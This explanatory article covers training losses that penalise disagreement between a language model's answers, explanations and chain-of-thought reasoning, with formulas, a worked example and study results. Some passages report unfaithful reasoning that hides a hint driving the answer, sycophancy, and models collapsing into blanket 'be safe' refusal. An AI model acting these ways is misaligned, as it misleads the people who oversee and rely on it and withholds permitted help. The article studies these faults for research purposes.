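# Training losses that penalise disagreement between a language model's answers, explanations and reasoning

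## What a consistency term is and why people propose one

Training adjusts a language model's parameters to lower a loss, which is a score of how far the model's outputs fall short of what the developer wants. Most losses are pointwise, meaning they score each output separately against a label or a reward. A consistency term is an extra part of the loss or reward that depends on how well two or more of the model's outputs fit together. Researchers propose such terms to keep models from contradicting themselves and, more ambitiously, to make models describe their own behaviour accurately.

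In an example from September 2023, ChatGPT answered "what is 7+8" with 15, but answered "False" when asked whether 7+8=15 was true or false. *Benchmarking and Improving Generator-Validator Consistency of Language Models* (Li, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2023) tests models on pairs of prompts like these, in which the first asks for an answer and the second asks the same model to judge that answer. GPT-4's two responses agreed on 75.8% of pairs, averaged over five tasks, where guessing would give about 50%. Agreement varied widely by task, from 95.3% on factual questions to 75.6% on addition and subtraction and 52.0% on a task in which an assigned persona clashed with the writing instruction. Newer models have since replaced these, but the 7+8 example still illustrates the limitation of a pointwise loss, which scores each answer separately and doesn't measure whether the answers agree.

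### Why a pointwise loss misses a contradiction

Suppose the training data contain the question "What is 7+8?" with the label 15, but not the question "Is it true that 7+8=15?" A model that answers 15 gets a perfect score, however it would answer the true-or-false question. Adding the second question with the label "True" fixes the problem for this sum, but the loss still doesn't penalise the contradiction itself, as the four possible outcomes show.

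| "What is 7+8?" | "7+8=15, true or false?" | Errors against the labels | Do the answers agree? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | True | 0 | yes |
| 15 | False | 1 | no |
| 14 | True | 1 | no |
| 14 | False | 2 | yes |

A pointwise loss penalises each wrong answer and ignores whether the answers agree. A consistency term penalises only disagreement, so it can be used on questions without labels, which is a large practical advantage. Its drawback is that a model that gives the same wrong answer twice scores as well as one that is right twice. Training can therefore produce surface agreement, where outputs match without being any more accurate. For this reason, a common design keeps the pointwise loss and adds the consistency term, multiplied by a weight (lambda) that sets how much agreement counts.

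None of the standard ways of training a language model includes the fourth column. Supervised fine-tuning trains an existing model further on example prompts with desired answers, raising the probability of each answer given its prompt. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, each answer receives a reward, and training makes the high-reward answers more likely. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) starts from two answers to the same prompt, one labelled as better, and raises the probability of the better answer relative to the worse. DPO compares the two answers only to rank them, and in its ordinary form the loss for each pair does not depend on how the model answers a different prompt.

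Another common tool is KL divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution lies from another. In fine-tuning, developers usually penalise the divergence between the trained model and the original so that training does not change the model more than necessary. The measure is asymmetric. The forum essay *Taking LLMs Seriously (As Language Models)* points out that the version common in reinforcement learning from human feedback penalises behaviours the original model lacked but hardly penalises the loss of behaviours it had. A consistency term can use KL divergence to compare the model's answers to two prompts that should get the same reply.

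### Three kinds of disagreement

The 7+8 case is a disagreement between answers to related questions. Two paraphrases should get the same answer, but a statement and its negation should get opposite ones, and "who is her father's father?" should get the same answer as asking who her father is and then who his father is. Sycophancy, the habit of shifting an answer toward what the user seems to believe or want, is also a disagreement of this kind, because the same question gets different answers depending on who appears to be asking.

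A model's behaviour can also contradict its explanation, meaning its account of why it gave an answer or how it would behave. If the explanation is that the model would refuse one request and grant another, anyone can test this by sending both requests. An explanation may read well and still predict the wrong behaviour. Its faithfulness is the degree to which it reports what drove the answer, regardless of how convincing a reader finds it.

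The remaining kind of disagreement is between a model's answer and the reasoning it wrote before answering, called a chain of thought. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2022) gives a simple example of such reasoning. Asked how many cars are in a car park after two join three, the model writes that there were 3, that 2 more arrived and that 3 + 2 = 5, and then gives its answer. Some mismatches are visible in the text, and *Reasoning Consistency Scanning* (2026) sorts these into subtypes, including reasoning reversal, where the answer contradicts the reasoning's conclusion, and reasoning abandonment, where the answer doesn't reflect specific considerations raised in the reasoning. A third subtype covers reasoning too thin to have plausibly produced the answer.

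Other mismatches are not visible in the text. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) describes a trigonometry problem to which experimenters added the hint "the answer is 4". The model's written steps led to 4, but analysis of its internal computation showed that it had worked backwards, producing an intermediate value of 0.8 because that value would lead to 4. This transcript would presumably pass a check that only tests whether the answer follows from the reasoning. Catching the problem requires comparing outputs with and without the hint. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes cases that such a comparison can reveal, in which a misleading hint changes the final answer while the chain of thought stays nearly unchanged and never mentions the hint. *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (2026) similarly found that when models reached opposite conclusions on the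 same question, their step-by-step reasoning remained highly similar and only the final attribution changed. GPT-4o was the only model tested whose reasoning differed by a statistically significant amount when its answer did.

### A different method with the same name

"Self-consistency" is also the name of a technique that involves no training. Wang and colleagues sampled 40 chains of thought for the same question, discarded the reasoning, and returned the most frequent final answer. On GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, this vote raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM-540B model from 56.5% to 74.4%. The model's parameters did not change, so a single answer sampled afterwards would be no better than before. The vote also compares only answers to the same question, so it could return "15" for the sum and "False" for the true-or-false version, and nothing in the procedure would reconcile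 them.

*Self-Consistency Is Losing Its Edge* (2025) reports that with modern models the gains from voting level off early and, in some configurations, turn into losses at high sample counts. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) gives a simple reason for such losses in small models on hard science problems. When the model's most likely answer is wrong, drawing more samples makes that answer more likely to win the vote.

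In *Self-Consistency Preference Optimization*, Prasad, Yuan and colleagues (2025) applied voting to training, teaching a model to prefer its consistent answers to its inconsistent ones. A model output used this way as a training target is called a pseudo-label. Training on a wrong majority answer changes the model, whereas a wrong vote when the model is in use spoils only one answer.

### Where the idea came from

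Consistency terms are older than chatbots. Image classifiers of the 2010s were trained with random changes, such as switching off some units or shifting the picture slightly, so the same photograph could get different predictions on different passes. *Regularization With Stochastic Transformations and Perturbations for Deep Semi-Supervised Learning* (Sajjadi, Javanmardi and Tasdizen, 2016) proposed a loss that penalises those differences. The loss was attractive because it needs no labels, and labelled photographs cost money while unlabelled ones are plentiful. *Adversarial Transformations for Semi-Supervised Learning* (2019) describes the general method, which is to minimise some distance, such as the KL divergence, between the predictions for an input and for a perturbed copy of it.

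Oliver, Odena and colleagues (2018) compared several of these methods on the same test in *Realistic Evaluation of Deep Semi-Supervised Learning Algorithms*. With only 4,000 labelled images from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures in ten classes, ordinary training gave an error rate of 20.3%. The simplest consistency term, the Π-Model, reduced this to 16.4%. Virtual adversarial training, which looks for the tiny change to an image that would most disturb the prediction and penalises the disturbance, reduced it to 13.9%. Two predictions trained to match each other make an unstable target, a problem that also arises in language models. A variant called Mean Teacher addresses this by computing one prediction from a running average of the network's earlier parameters, which gives the other a steadier target.

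The gains were real, though Oliver and colleagues also found them smaller than earlier papers had claimed once the ordinary baseline was tuned equally carefully. Performance could degrade badly when the unlabelled images came from classes outside the task. The setting also favoured consistency terms, because labels stayed in the loss throughout and the relation was hardly open to dispute, since a slightly shifted picture of a dog still shows a dog. Fewer relations between sentences are that safe to assume.

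Early proposals to use consistency terms with language models appeared in informal posts. On the discussion forum LessWrong, ryan_greenblatt (2021), in *Naive self-supervised approaches to truthful AI*, suggested asking a model questions, having a "judge" copy of the same model assess whether the answers were truthful, and training the first copy to give answers the judge rates as truthful more often. ryan_greenblatt expected little from this, thinking the model would most likely adapt the style of its answers to look more truthful to itself, with an unknown amount of real improvement. One commenter had heard of similar unpublished experiments that did help. ryan_greenblatt also sketched a variant in which the model answers the same question once after examples of conspiracy-minded answers and once after examples of truthful ones. The second answer is a fixed target, and the model is trained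 to match it in the first setting.

*Automating Consistency*, a later post, proposes a remedy for chatbots that say something false and then defend it with invented justifications. The model makes a claim and gives statements to support it. The trainer then removes the context and asks the model two separate questions about each supporting statement: whether it is true, and whether it would support the claim if it were true. If the model answers "no" to either, the trainer strongly penalises the original output. The trainer then repeats the procedure for each supporting statement, checking the statements that support it, and so on down the tree.

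The scheme depends mainly on removing the earlier conversation, because a model that can still see it may simply continue its earlier justification when judging the statement. Without the conversation, the verdict has to come from what the model would ordinarily say about that statement. The scheme should therefore catch reasons invented to justify a particular answer. It would not catch a false belief that the model holds consistently, because the model would affirm the false support in both settings.

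*llm coherentization as an obvious low hanging fruit to try* is closer to the old image methods. It proposes generating many variations of a prompt and training the model, through KL divergence or by matching its internal activations, to behave as similarly as possible on all of them. However, the post lists "Alice is talking with her friend" as a variation of "Alice and Bob are talking together", even though it omits Bob's name. A model trained to continue both sentences identically would have to ignore that difference. A commenter also worried that the training might produce "more consistent surface outputs" without changing the behaviours that matter for safety, and suggested a simple test of training on paraphrases only, then checking whether the model also becomes harder to trick into breaking its rules.

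### The argument for a common cause

Pres, Li and colleagues (2026) brought these scattered ideas together in *Position*, a paper presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning. They argue that several persistent faults of language models come from a single modelling assumption, that behaviour can be specified and evaluated one input at a time.

Sycophancy, contradictory facts and unfaithful reasoning are all errors in how a model's outputs relate to one another, so a pointwise loss, which scores each output separately, cannot measure them. A sycophantic model changes its answer to the same question when the user expresses a different opinion, though each reply may look reasonable by itself. A model trained to affirm a new fact about Emperor Meiji may still accept statements the fact rules out, because the training covered only one prompt, not its implications. The test for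 unfaithful reasoning is to alter whatever the chain of thought named as decisive and see whether the answer changes as the reasoning implied.

The proposed solution is a consistency function, a rule that takes a set of prompts and outputs and scores how well they agree. In the simplest version, the score is 0 if they agree and −1 if they do not. Each relation needs its own rule, but the same training machinery can work for all of them. Pres and colleagues accept that pointwise training could produce consistency as a by-product if the data covered enough cases, but they doubt it will, because developers have nearly used up the easily available text and the largest models still have these faults.

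When an explanation and a behaviour disagree, training can raise the consistency score by changing either one. If a model describes itself as harmless and then gives harmful help, correcting the description would raise the score as much as correcting the conduct. The developer therefore has to pick a reference side, the output that stays fixed while the other changes. Pres and colleagues treat the two directions as separate programmes, one aimed at honest self-description and the other at using the model's descriptions and judgements to improve what it does. The second programme relies on the hope that improving consistency will also improve accuracy, which *Improving LLMs via Validator-to-Generator Alignment* (2026) explicitly calls an intuition.

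Pres and colleagues make a better case that training overlooks these faults than that the faults share a cause. They themselves trace sycophancy to training on human preferences, which can reward agreement with the user. The lack of a consistency term explains why training fails to remove the habit, but does little to explain how it arose. If the faults had one root, training against one of them should reduce the others. Pres and colleagues hope for something like this, by analogy with instruction tuning, where practice on some kinds of instruction carries over to new ones, but theirs is a position paper and reports no experiment that would show it. They also grant that strong pressure toward consistency might produce a more strategic model. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, by Africa and Mani, describes these methods as simple, scalable and largely label-free, but their effects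 on alignment as poorly understood.

Pres and colleagues discuss at length the objection that the approach only moves the difficulty elsewhere, since someone must still specify which outputs should agree and in what way, and collect the sets of prompts to check. They reply that this is an easier problem, because noticing that two answers conflict is easier than writing the correct answer, so another language model can often act as judge. They add that the training requires no new skill, because it only constrains behaviour the model can already produce.

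This seems right for sums and plain factual contradictions. It is less convincing for looser relations, as the vanishing Bob example suggests. The premise that checking is easy also fits poorly with the results of Li and colleagues, whose models often rejected their own answers when asked to check them. Those results do not refute the premise, because judging whether two answers conflict is a narrower task than judging whether one is correct. Some relations also need outside facts. Comparing a model's stated confidence with its accuracy requires knowing which answers were right, as Pres and colleagues acknowledge. And where people do the judging, they can reward an explanation because it sounds plausible, which is the failure that a consistency term for explanations was supposed to remove.

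## Writing the loss

Before training a model for consistency, a developer has to decide which outputs should fit together, how to measure a mismatch as a number, how to use that number in training, and whether to hold one output fixed while the other changes. These choices determine whether the model becomes more or less confident in a true claim, as the example below shows with two probabilities.

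### The relation

In their position paper, Pres and colleagues write most consistency rules about answers in one form: if the inputs stand in relation R, the outputs must stand in relation S. For paraphrases, R holds when the prompts have the same meaning, and S holds when the answers are equivalent. Two unrelated prompts don't satisfy R, so the rule holds trivially and the loss term doesn't penalise their answers.

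Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, had used the same form to test the probabilities that models assign to future events. A model that gives each of two rival parties a 60% chance of winning the same election has made a mistake that is detectable before the result is known. Four of their ten conditions cover most of what a consistency term for factual answers needs.

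| Relation between the claims | Condition on the probabilities |
|---|---|
| B is a paraphrase of A | P(A) = P(B) |
| B is the negation of A | P(A) + P(B) = 1 |
| A implies B | P(A) ≤ P(B) |
| B is conditional on A | P(A) × P(B given A) = P(A and B) |

Africa and Mani define a narrower objective, a distance similar to the one used for image classifiers. It can compare internal states as well as outputs. This suits paraphrases but doesn't directly express negation or implication.

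Negation is also harder to specify when the question is open-ended. Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, found that recent models repeat the same answer under negation in 37–71% of cases, for example replying "Madrid" when asked what is not the capital of Spain. Here S can't specify a single right answer, because Paris and Lima would both be correct, so it can only require the answer to change. Yoon and colleagues propose a loss that requires a larger shift in preference when the model was more confident of its original answer. Training with this loss led to fewer negation failures and reduced general ability less than standard fine-tuning did.

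To compare the model's descriptions of itself with its behaviour, R pairs a question about the model, such as how it handles requests for insults, with an actual request for an insult. S holds if the model's description predicts its response to that request.

An error in R does more harm than an error in a single label because it trains the model to link two things that don't belong together. Paleka and colleagues had GPT-4o write negations and combinations of their questions, then used another model call to reject sets that did not fit, such as a "negation" whose fine print kept it from being the true opposite of the original. This check is even more important when such sets are used for training than when they are used for testing.

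### The score

The score that needs the least compute is an exact match between strings. It works for "15" and "True" but counts "fifteen" as a contradiction of "15". For longer answers, *Improving Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Systems with Group Similarity Rewards* (2025) describes a reward based on BLEU, which counts the words and short phrases that two texts share. In that paper, training with BLEU made the information in the answers as consistent as training with a similarity measure that needs more compute. Word overlap can still miss contradictions, because "the drug is safe" and "the drug is not safe" share nearly every word.

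Token probabilities give a finer score because they can change before the answer does. They also vary smoothly with the model's parameters, so ordinary gradient descent can use them directly. In *Logically Consistent Language Models via Neuro-Symbolic Integration*, Calanzone, Teso and Vergari (2025) ask a yes-or-no question and read off the probability that the next word is "yes" or "true". Llama-2 70B, for instance, answered "true" both when asked whether an albatross is an organism and when asked whether it is not one. The method needs one-word answers, and Calanzone and colleagues use several prompt formats because they warn that the answer can depend heavily on the format. *From Token Probabilities to Semantic Constraints* (2026) reports low consistency under negation across model families, and consistency under implication that often fell as models grew.

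The formula used to score inconsistency also matters. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023) measures a negation failure by how far the two probabilities are from summing to 1, so the pairs (0.5, 0.6) and (0.89, 0.01) score equally badly, at 0.1 each. Paleka and colleagues find this counter-intuitive; the second pair gives the same event a 1% chance and, by implication, an 11% chance, which are very different claims. Their alternative measure is the profit a trader could guarantee by betting against the model's inconsistent odds, which is about 0.01 for the first pair and 0.057 for the second.

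A program can score some relations exactly with a formula, though few relations between sentences have one. Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Self-CTRL*, trained a model to simulate flips of named coins and to state each coin's bias. The score is the average log-probability of the model's own flips under the bias it stated. If 70 of 100 flips come up heads, a stated bias of 0.5 scores −0.69 and a stated bias of 0.7 scores −0.61, the highest possible score for those flips.

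Everything else needs a judge, usually another language model. A judge can read free text, but its own opinions can affect its ratings. In the same work, Pres and colleagues wanted judges to estimate how likely a response was under the model's stated rule. The estimates varied too little to train on, and it was hard to stop the judges from rating whether a response was good instead of whether it followed the rule. They settled for asking whether the response complies with the rule, and averaged the ratings of eight judges prompted with conflicting moral outlooks, so that a vague rule would be less likely to satisfy all of them. They call giving up the likelihood estimates their biggest limitation. A vague rule is easy to comply with but barely helps a user predict what the model will do.

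Scoring methods can also be combined. *OS-Oracle* (2025) describes a model that judges actions in graphical interfaces and is rewarded when its verdict matches the reasoning written before it. Fixed rules extract the conclusion from the reasoning, and a small language model does this when the rules fail.

### How the score enters training

T(θ) is the pointwise objective of a model with parameters θ, with the sign chosen so that higher is better. C(θ) is the average consistency score of the outputs the model samples, which is 0 if the outputs are always consistent and negative otherwise. Pres and colleagues give three ways to combine T and C.

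- **Hard constraint:** maximise T(θ) subject to C(θ) ≥ 0.
- **Weighted penalty:** maximise T(θ) + λC(θ).
- **Projection:** maximise T(θ) − D(θ), where D(θ) is the smallest KL divergence, KL(r ‖ model), between any consistent distribution r and the model's own.

Two of these formulas differ from the printed versions. The position paper omits "≥ 0" from the hard constraint, but its definition of a consistent distribution uses the same inequality, so the meaning is clear. It also prints a plus sign before the divergence in the third formula. Because the formula is maximised, a plus sign would push the model away from the consistent distributions, so a minus sign must be intended.

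Under the hard constraint, C can't exceed 0, so the model must never contradict itself on the prompts in question. Gradient training can't normally enforce this. In practice, developers apply the constraint when the model is in use, by sampling several sets of answers and discarding any set whose answers contradict each other. This improves the outputs without changing the model's parameters.

"Consistency term" most often means the weighted penalty. If the score is a smooth function of token probabilities, gradient descent can minimise it directly. If it is a judge's verdict on sampled text, it has no usable gradient, so the developer needs reinforcement learning. This is usually a policy gradient method, which raises each sampled output's probability in proportion to its score. Many recent systems compare each output's score with the average of a group sampled together, so a group provides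 no training signal when its outputs all get the same score, whether because all are consistent or all are inconsistent.

The developer can also implement the weighted penalty by applying DPO to preference pairs of consistent and inconsistent answers, much as Prasad and colleagues did. DPO's loss measures each answer's probability relative to the starting model's, so it already includes a pull back toward that model.

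Projection has the simplest recipe. The developer samples sets of outputs from the model, keeps those that pass the consistency check, and fine-tunes the model on them. The kept sets are samples from the consistent distribution closest to the model's own, and fine-tuning moves the model toward that distribution. Pres and colleagues call this the most common approach in earlier work, which usually ran a single round, and suggest repeating it.

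Calanzone and colleagues use nearly the same objective, but they differentiate it directly instead of sampling answers. Their loss is −log of the probability that the model's answers satisfy the rule. They compute that probability by adding up the probability of every combination of true and false that the rule allows. For a 0-or-−1 score and independently sampled answers, the loss is exactly the divergence D above. The number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of facts, so they first compile each rule into a compact circuit. In their experiments, compiling a rule and computing its loss took 2.5 milliseconds.

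### Which output stays fixed

By default, a consistency term changes both outputs. Developers often trust one output more and make it the reference, usually by stopping its gradient. The training software then treats the reference as a constant when working out how to change the parameters, so the term pushes only the other output to change. Africa and Mani tested a method that pulls the model's internal activations on a cued prompt toward those on the clean prompt, with the gradient stopped on the clean ones. Sampling the clean answer once and using the text as a training target has the same effect as stopping the gradient.

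Stopping the gradient doesn't freeze the reference output, however. Both outputs come from the same parameters, so an update that corrects one can shift the other, and the target drifts if the software recomputes the reference at each step. A stored answer or a frozen copy of the model avoids this. In *Self-CTRL*, Pres and colleagues train explanations to match behaviour, or behaviour to match explanations, by scoring candidates for one against the current model's most probable output for the other. When they train only one, they add a separate penalty to limit drift in the other. They note that taking the reference from the original model would enforce consistency with that model instead.

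### A worked example

Suppose a model gives claim A the probability p = 0.8 and "not A" the probability q = 0.5. The two should sum to 1 but sum to 1.3, so the penalty λ(p + q − 1)² is 0.3²λ = 0.09λ.

If p and q are free parameters and the model gets no label, gradient descent lowers both by equal steps, because the penalty has the same slope, 2λ(p + q − 1), with respect to each. Each falls by 0.15, half the excess of 0.3, so training ends at p = 0.65 and q = 0.35. The penalty is then zero, but the model is less confident in a true statement than it was before. The weight λ affects the speed of training but not the endpoint.

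The penalty also improved the model's answer about "not A", which was the worse of the two, by as much as it worsened the other. The squared distance from the pair to the truth (p = 1, q = 0) fell from 0.29 to 0.245. But the squared distance to the exact opposite of the truth (p = 0, q = 1) fell by the same amount, from 0.89 to 0.845. That false pair also sums to 1, so it incurs no penalty either. The penalty moves the model's answers onto the line that joins these two points, without favouring either end.

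Other choices lead to quite different places from the same start.

| Training rule | Final p | Final q |
|---|---|---|
| Squared penalty, both free | 0.65 | 0.35 |
| Squared penalty, p fixed | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Squared penalty, q fixed | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Consistent odds from the betting measure of Paleka and colleagues | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| One round of filtering and fine-tuning | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Reward for sampled answers that agree, run to the end | 1.00 | 0.00 |

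The rows with one side fixed show how much the choice of reference matters. Holding p fixed corrects the worse answer and leaves the better one unchanged, while holding q fixed lowers the better answer to 50/50.

In the filtering row, a model that answers both questions many times calls A true and "not A" false in 0.8 × 0.5 = 40% of pairs, and does the reverse in 0.2 × 0.5 = 10%. The filter discards the other half. A is true in four out of five of the remaining pairs, so a model fine-tuned to match them ends at 0.8 and 0.2. A second round would take p to about 0.94 and a third to above 0.99. Filtering therefore makes the model more certain of the answer it already favoured, which is true in this example but would be reinforced in the same way if it were false.

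The last row has the same cause. A score on sampled answers can still penalise a model when p and q sum to 1. A model at 0.65 and 0.35 would contradict itself in about 45% of sampled pairs only because it is unsure, and it could stop only by becoming certain. It is better to score probabilities where honest uncertainty matters.

Now add a label saying that A is true, with the usual pointwise loss, −log p. On its own this drives p to 1 and leaves q at 0.5, so the contradiction gets worse and the unweighted penalty rises from 0.09 to 0.25. With both terms, the total loss is

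−log p + λ(p + q − 1)²

and it reaches zero only at p = 1 and q = 0. The false solution at p = 0 now has an infinite cost. The label has fixed the answer to the question it covers, and the consistency term has carried it over to the question it doesn't cover. This is the best case for the whole approach, and it depends entirely on the label. A wrong label on A would send q to 1 just as efficiently.

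The weight λ also begins to matter. At the start, the label pulls p up with a slope of 1.25 and the penalty pulls it down with a slope of 0.6λ. If λ is above about 2.1, the model first becomes less sure of A and recovers only as q falls. If p and q could change independently and training had unlimited steps, the model would always become sure of A eventually. But a real model's answers share parameters and its training stops at some point, so a large λ could leave it stuck partway.

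### Degenerate solutions and the usual guards

A degenerate solution reduces the consistency penalty to zero with answers that are useless or false. Under the negation rule, p = 0, q = 1 is one such solution, and p = q = 0.5 is another, even if the model gives those probabilities for every statement. A model can satisfy a paraphrase rule by giving the same reply to every prompt. It can satisfy "if A then B" by denying A, because the implication holds whenever A is false. For example, a model that assigns a high probability to "a daffodil is a flower" and a low one to "a daffodil is mortal" can satisfy "flowers are mortal" by lowering the first probability.

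In *Towards Logically Consistent Language Models via Probabilistic Reasoning*, an earlier version of their work, Calanzone, Teso and Vergari (2024) acknowledge that their consistency loss alone "can hinder factuality" for this reason. They therefore write known facts into the rule, so that "the daffodil is a flower, and if it is a flower it is mortal" permits only one combination of truth values. A baseline in the same work shows that a consistency score can make a model look better than it is. After ordinary fine-tuning on one set of facts, about 90% of them false, a small model tended to call everything false. On new entities, its logical consistency was 0.72, but its F1 score, which measures how well it picked out true statements on a scale from 0 to 1, was only 0.03. The model trained on the same facts with the combined loss had an F1 score of 0.96 and a consistency of 0.99.

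Free text gives a model more ways to be consistent without being informative. In the *Self-CTRL* experiments, models prompted to describe their own conduct often collapsed toward the principle "be safe" in every situation. Pres and colleagues observe that this description may be accurate by the model's own standard of safety, but it doesn't let anyone predict when the model will refuse. A model that describes itself as refusing every request, and does refuse them all, is also perfectly consistent.

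Keeping the task loss is the main guard against false solutions. In the worked example, the label ruled out the false solution, and *OS-Oracle* likewise combines its consistency reward with rewards for accuracy and format in a weighted sum. Without labels, the developer has to reward usefulness in another way. When training behaviour, Pres and colleagues add a reward, with a weight of 0.4, for engaging with a request unless the stated rule calls for refusal, and they continue ordinary instruction training alongside. They also ask for specific criteria in the explanations instead of general principles. The prompts matter as much as the reward. If the model complies with every request in the training set, a vague rule scores as well as a precise one, because no example tests the boundary. Pres and colleagues had this problem with Qwen3-8B, which rarely refuses.

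The other common guard is a KL penalty to the starting model. *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment* (2026) gives the standard form for fine-tuning, which adds β times KL(trained model ‖ starting model) to the task loss. Setting β = 0 gives ordinary fine-tuning, and larger values hold the model closer to the starting model. In the worked example, moving to 0.65 and 0.35 gives a KL divergence of about 0.11 summed over the two answers, while moving to the false pair at 0 and 1 gives about 2.30. The false solution gets the larger penalty only because the starting model already leaned toward the truth. If the starting model had been mistaken, the same penalty would have helped preserve the mistake. The penalty also pulls p and q back toward their original values, so some of the contradiction remains unless β is zero.

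This form of the penalty also hardly increases when the model loses behaviours. *ARMOR* (2026) explains that a model can therefore collapse onto a few shortcuts with little penalty, as long as the reference model already used them sometimes. For a chatbot that already refuses some requests, blanket caution is one such shortcut. *Self-CTRL* uses the divergence in the opposite direction, estimating it by sampling answers from the starting model and penalising the trained model for assigning them low probability. This discourages the model from losing behaviours, but only on the prompts sampled.

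There is no settled answer on how strong the KL penalty should be. *Enhancing Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning with an Online Refiner* (2026) notes that the penalty helps prevent incoherent output but also limits how far the model can move, and that removing it is often unwise. *Enhancing the Code Reasoning Capabilities of LLMs via Consistency-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) nevertheless reports a run without the penalty, so that the consistency-aware reward alone would shape the model. Removing it is a reasonable risk when a program can check the answers, but it is much riskier when a judge reads free text, because a model can easily reach meaningless agreement, as the "be safe" collapse shows.

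## Making answers to related questions agree

Researchers usually build data for a consistency term by turning one question into several whose answers constrain each other. A follow-up prompt may ask the model to check its first answer, judge a consequence of it, or answer the same question in another language, such as Swahili. None of this needs labels, so accuracy can rise or fall as agreement increases, and both happened in the studies below.

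### Producing an answer and checking it

Li and colleagues, who documented the 7+8 contradiction, also tried to remove it through training. They paired each of the model's answers with the model's own verdict on it, kept the pairs in which the verdict fit the answer, and fine-tuned the model on both the answers and the verdicts. They then used the fine-tuned model to produce the next batch of pairs.

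A model that approved every answer would always pass this check. On some tasks, Li and colleagues therefore sometimes ask the model, at random, for a wrong answer, so that the consistent verdict is "false". On other tasks, they show the model its answer and an alternative in random order and ask which is better.

They tested this on Alpaca-30B, an open model from 2023, using six tasks, including arithmetic, trivia and rewriting text in a given style. The averages across tasks were as follows.

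| Training | Answer and verdict agree | Accuracy of answers | Accuracy of verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65% | 64% | 80% |
| Round 1 | 86% | 76% | 87% |
| Round 2 | 93% | 77% | 88% |
| Round 3 | 94% | 74% | 88% |

Fine-tuning on all the pairs, without the filter, left agreement at 63%, so the improvement came from the filter. Accuracy rose without labels because the filter selected better data. In arithmetic, 83% of the answers that passed were correct, against 66% of all answers. Filtering helped the smaller Alpaca-7B much less, with 43% of the answers that passed correct, against 39% of all answers. After training, its verdicts improved, but its arithmetic accuracy fell slightly, from 39% to 37%. The method seems to need a model that is already right fairly often.

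Further rounds can also undo the gain. In one task, the model must change a single number in a sum to reach a new total. Its accuracy rose from 44% to 63% in the first round but had fallen to 48% after the third. The drop did not show in the agreement score, which stayed at 97%.

Li and colleagues check only the answer the model gives. In *RankAlign*, Rodriguez, Ding and colleagues (2025) consider all candidate answers, and want the ones a model is more likely to produce to also be the ones it is more likely to affirm. Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, fails this test in both directions. It affirms that a poodle is a mammal but gives "mammal" a fairly low probability as the next word after "A poodle is a kind of". Its most likely continuation of "Olives are a kind of" is "fruit", yet it denies that olives are fruit.

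Their loss compares two question-and-answer pairs. If the model is more likely to produce the first answer than the second, the loss is

−log σ(log P(yes to the first) − log P(yes to the second))

where σ is the function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The loss falls as the verdicts come to follow the same order as the answers, so the produced answers are the reference side. The correlation between the two sets of scores rose by 31.8 points on average, on a scale where 100 is perfect.

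After training with RankAlign, Llama models kept most of their accuracy in producing answers, but Gemma did much worse on trivia questions. Its score for ranking the correct answer near the top fell from 52.8 to 9.6 (100 would mean always first), and the share of correct answers it affirmed fell from 64% to 40%. The loss contains only yes-or-no probabilities, so the produced answers were the reference side, and they drifted even though the loss did not train them directly. The main version of RankAlign has no KL penalty to limit this drift.

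A successor by some of the same researchers, *Improving LLMs via Validator-to-Generator Alignment*, argues that the two scores shouldn't match in the first place. "Heart attack" and "myocardial infarction" can both be correct answers, and a model should affirm both, but it would be odd for it to produce both equally often. The proposed correction compares how often the model produces an answer when asked for a right one with how often it produces the same answer when asked for a wrong one. For an idealised consistent agent,

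P(yes) / P(no) = P(answer, when asked for a right one) / P(answer, when asked for a wrong one) × r

where r is close to 1 if the frequency of a word doesn't depend on whether it is correct. Suppose a model asked for a noble gas produces "helium" 40% of the time and "oganesson" 0.1% of the time. Asked for a gas that isn't noble, it produces them 0.4% and 0.001% of the time. The raw probabilities differ 400-fold, but both ratios are 100, so the model should affirm both answers with about 99% confidence.

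The training then reverses the direction of RankAlign by making the corrected scores of the produced answers follow the order of the verdicts. The loss also includes ordinary labelled terms for answers and verdicts, and the training drops any labelled pair in which following the verdict would lower a correct answer's score or raise a wrong one's. Correlation rose by up to 27 points over the best earlier alignment method. The measure of how reliably correct answers outscore incorrect ones rose by up to 7.3 points, and the verdicts got no worse. This is a better result than RankAlign's, but it is hard to say how much of it agreement alone would have achieved without the labels.

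*The Future of Facts* (2026) gives some support for trusting the verdicts. In its experiments, models learned to verify a fact before they could produce it, and verification survived later training better than production did. But after a fact was updated, a model could affirm both the old answer and the new one. In that case its verdicts are a poor reference, because they don't distinguish the new answer from the old one.

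### A claim and its consequences

When a fact changes, everything that follows from it should change too. Akyürek, Akyürek and colleagues (2024), in *Deductive Closure Training of Language Models for Coherence, Accuracy, and Updatability*, train for this directly. The deductive closure of a set of statements is everything that can be inferred from them, and the method has the model write out a small part of it:

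1. Start from a seed statement.
2. Prompt the model to write statements that the seed implies and statements that contradict it. Optionally, ask the model to double-check each relation.
3. Ask the model how likely each statement is to be true, taken by itself.
4. Consider every way of marking the statements true or false that respects the relations, and choose the one with the highest combined probability.
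5. Fine-tune the model on the statements marked true. For fact-checking, also train it to answer "false" to the others.

For example, suppose the model gives a probability of 0.6 to the seed "Country music originated in the United Kingdom" and 0.9 to the contradicting statement "Country music originated in the United States". They can't both be true. Marking only the seed true scores 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06, marking only the other true scores 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36, and marking both false scores 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.04. The second option scores highest, so the seed is marked false even though the model rated it more likely true than false.

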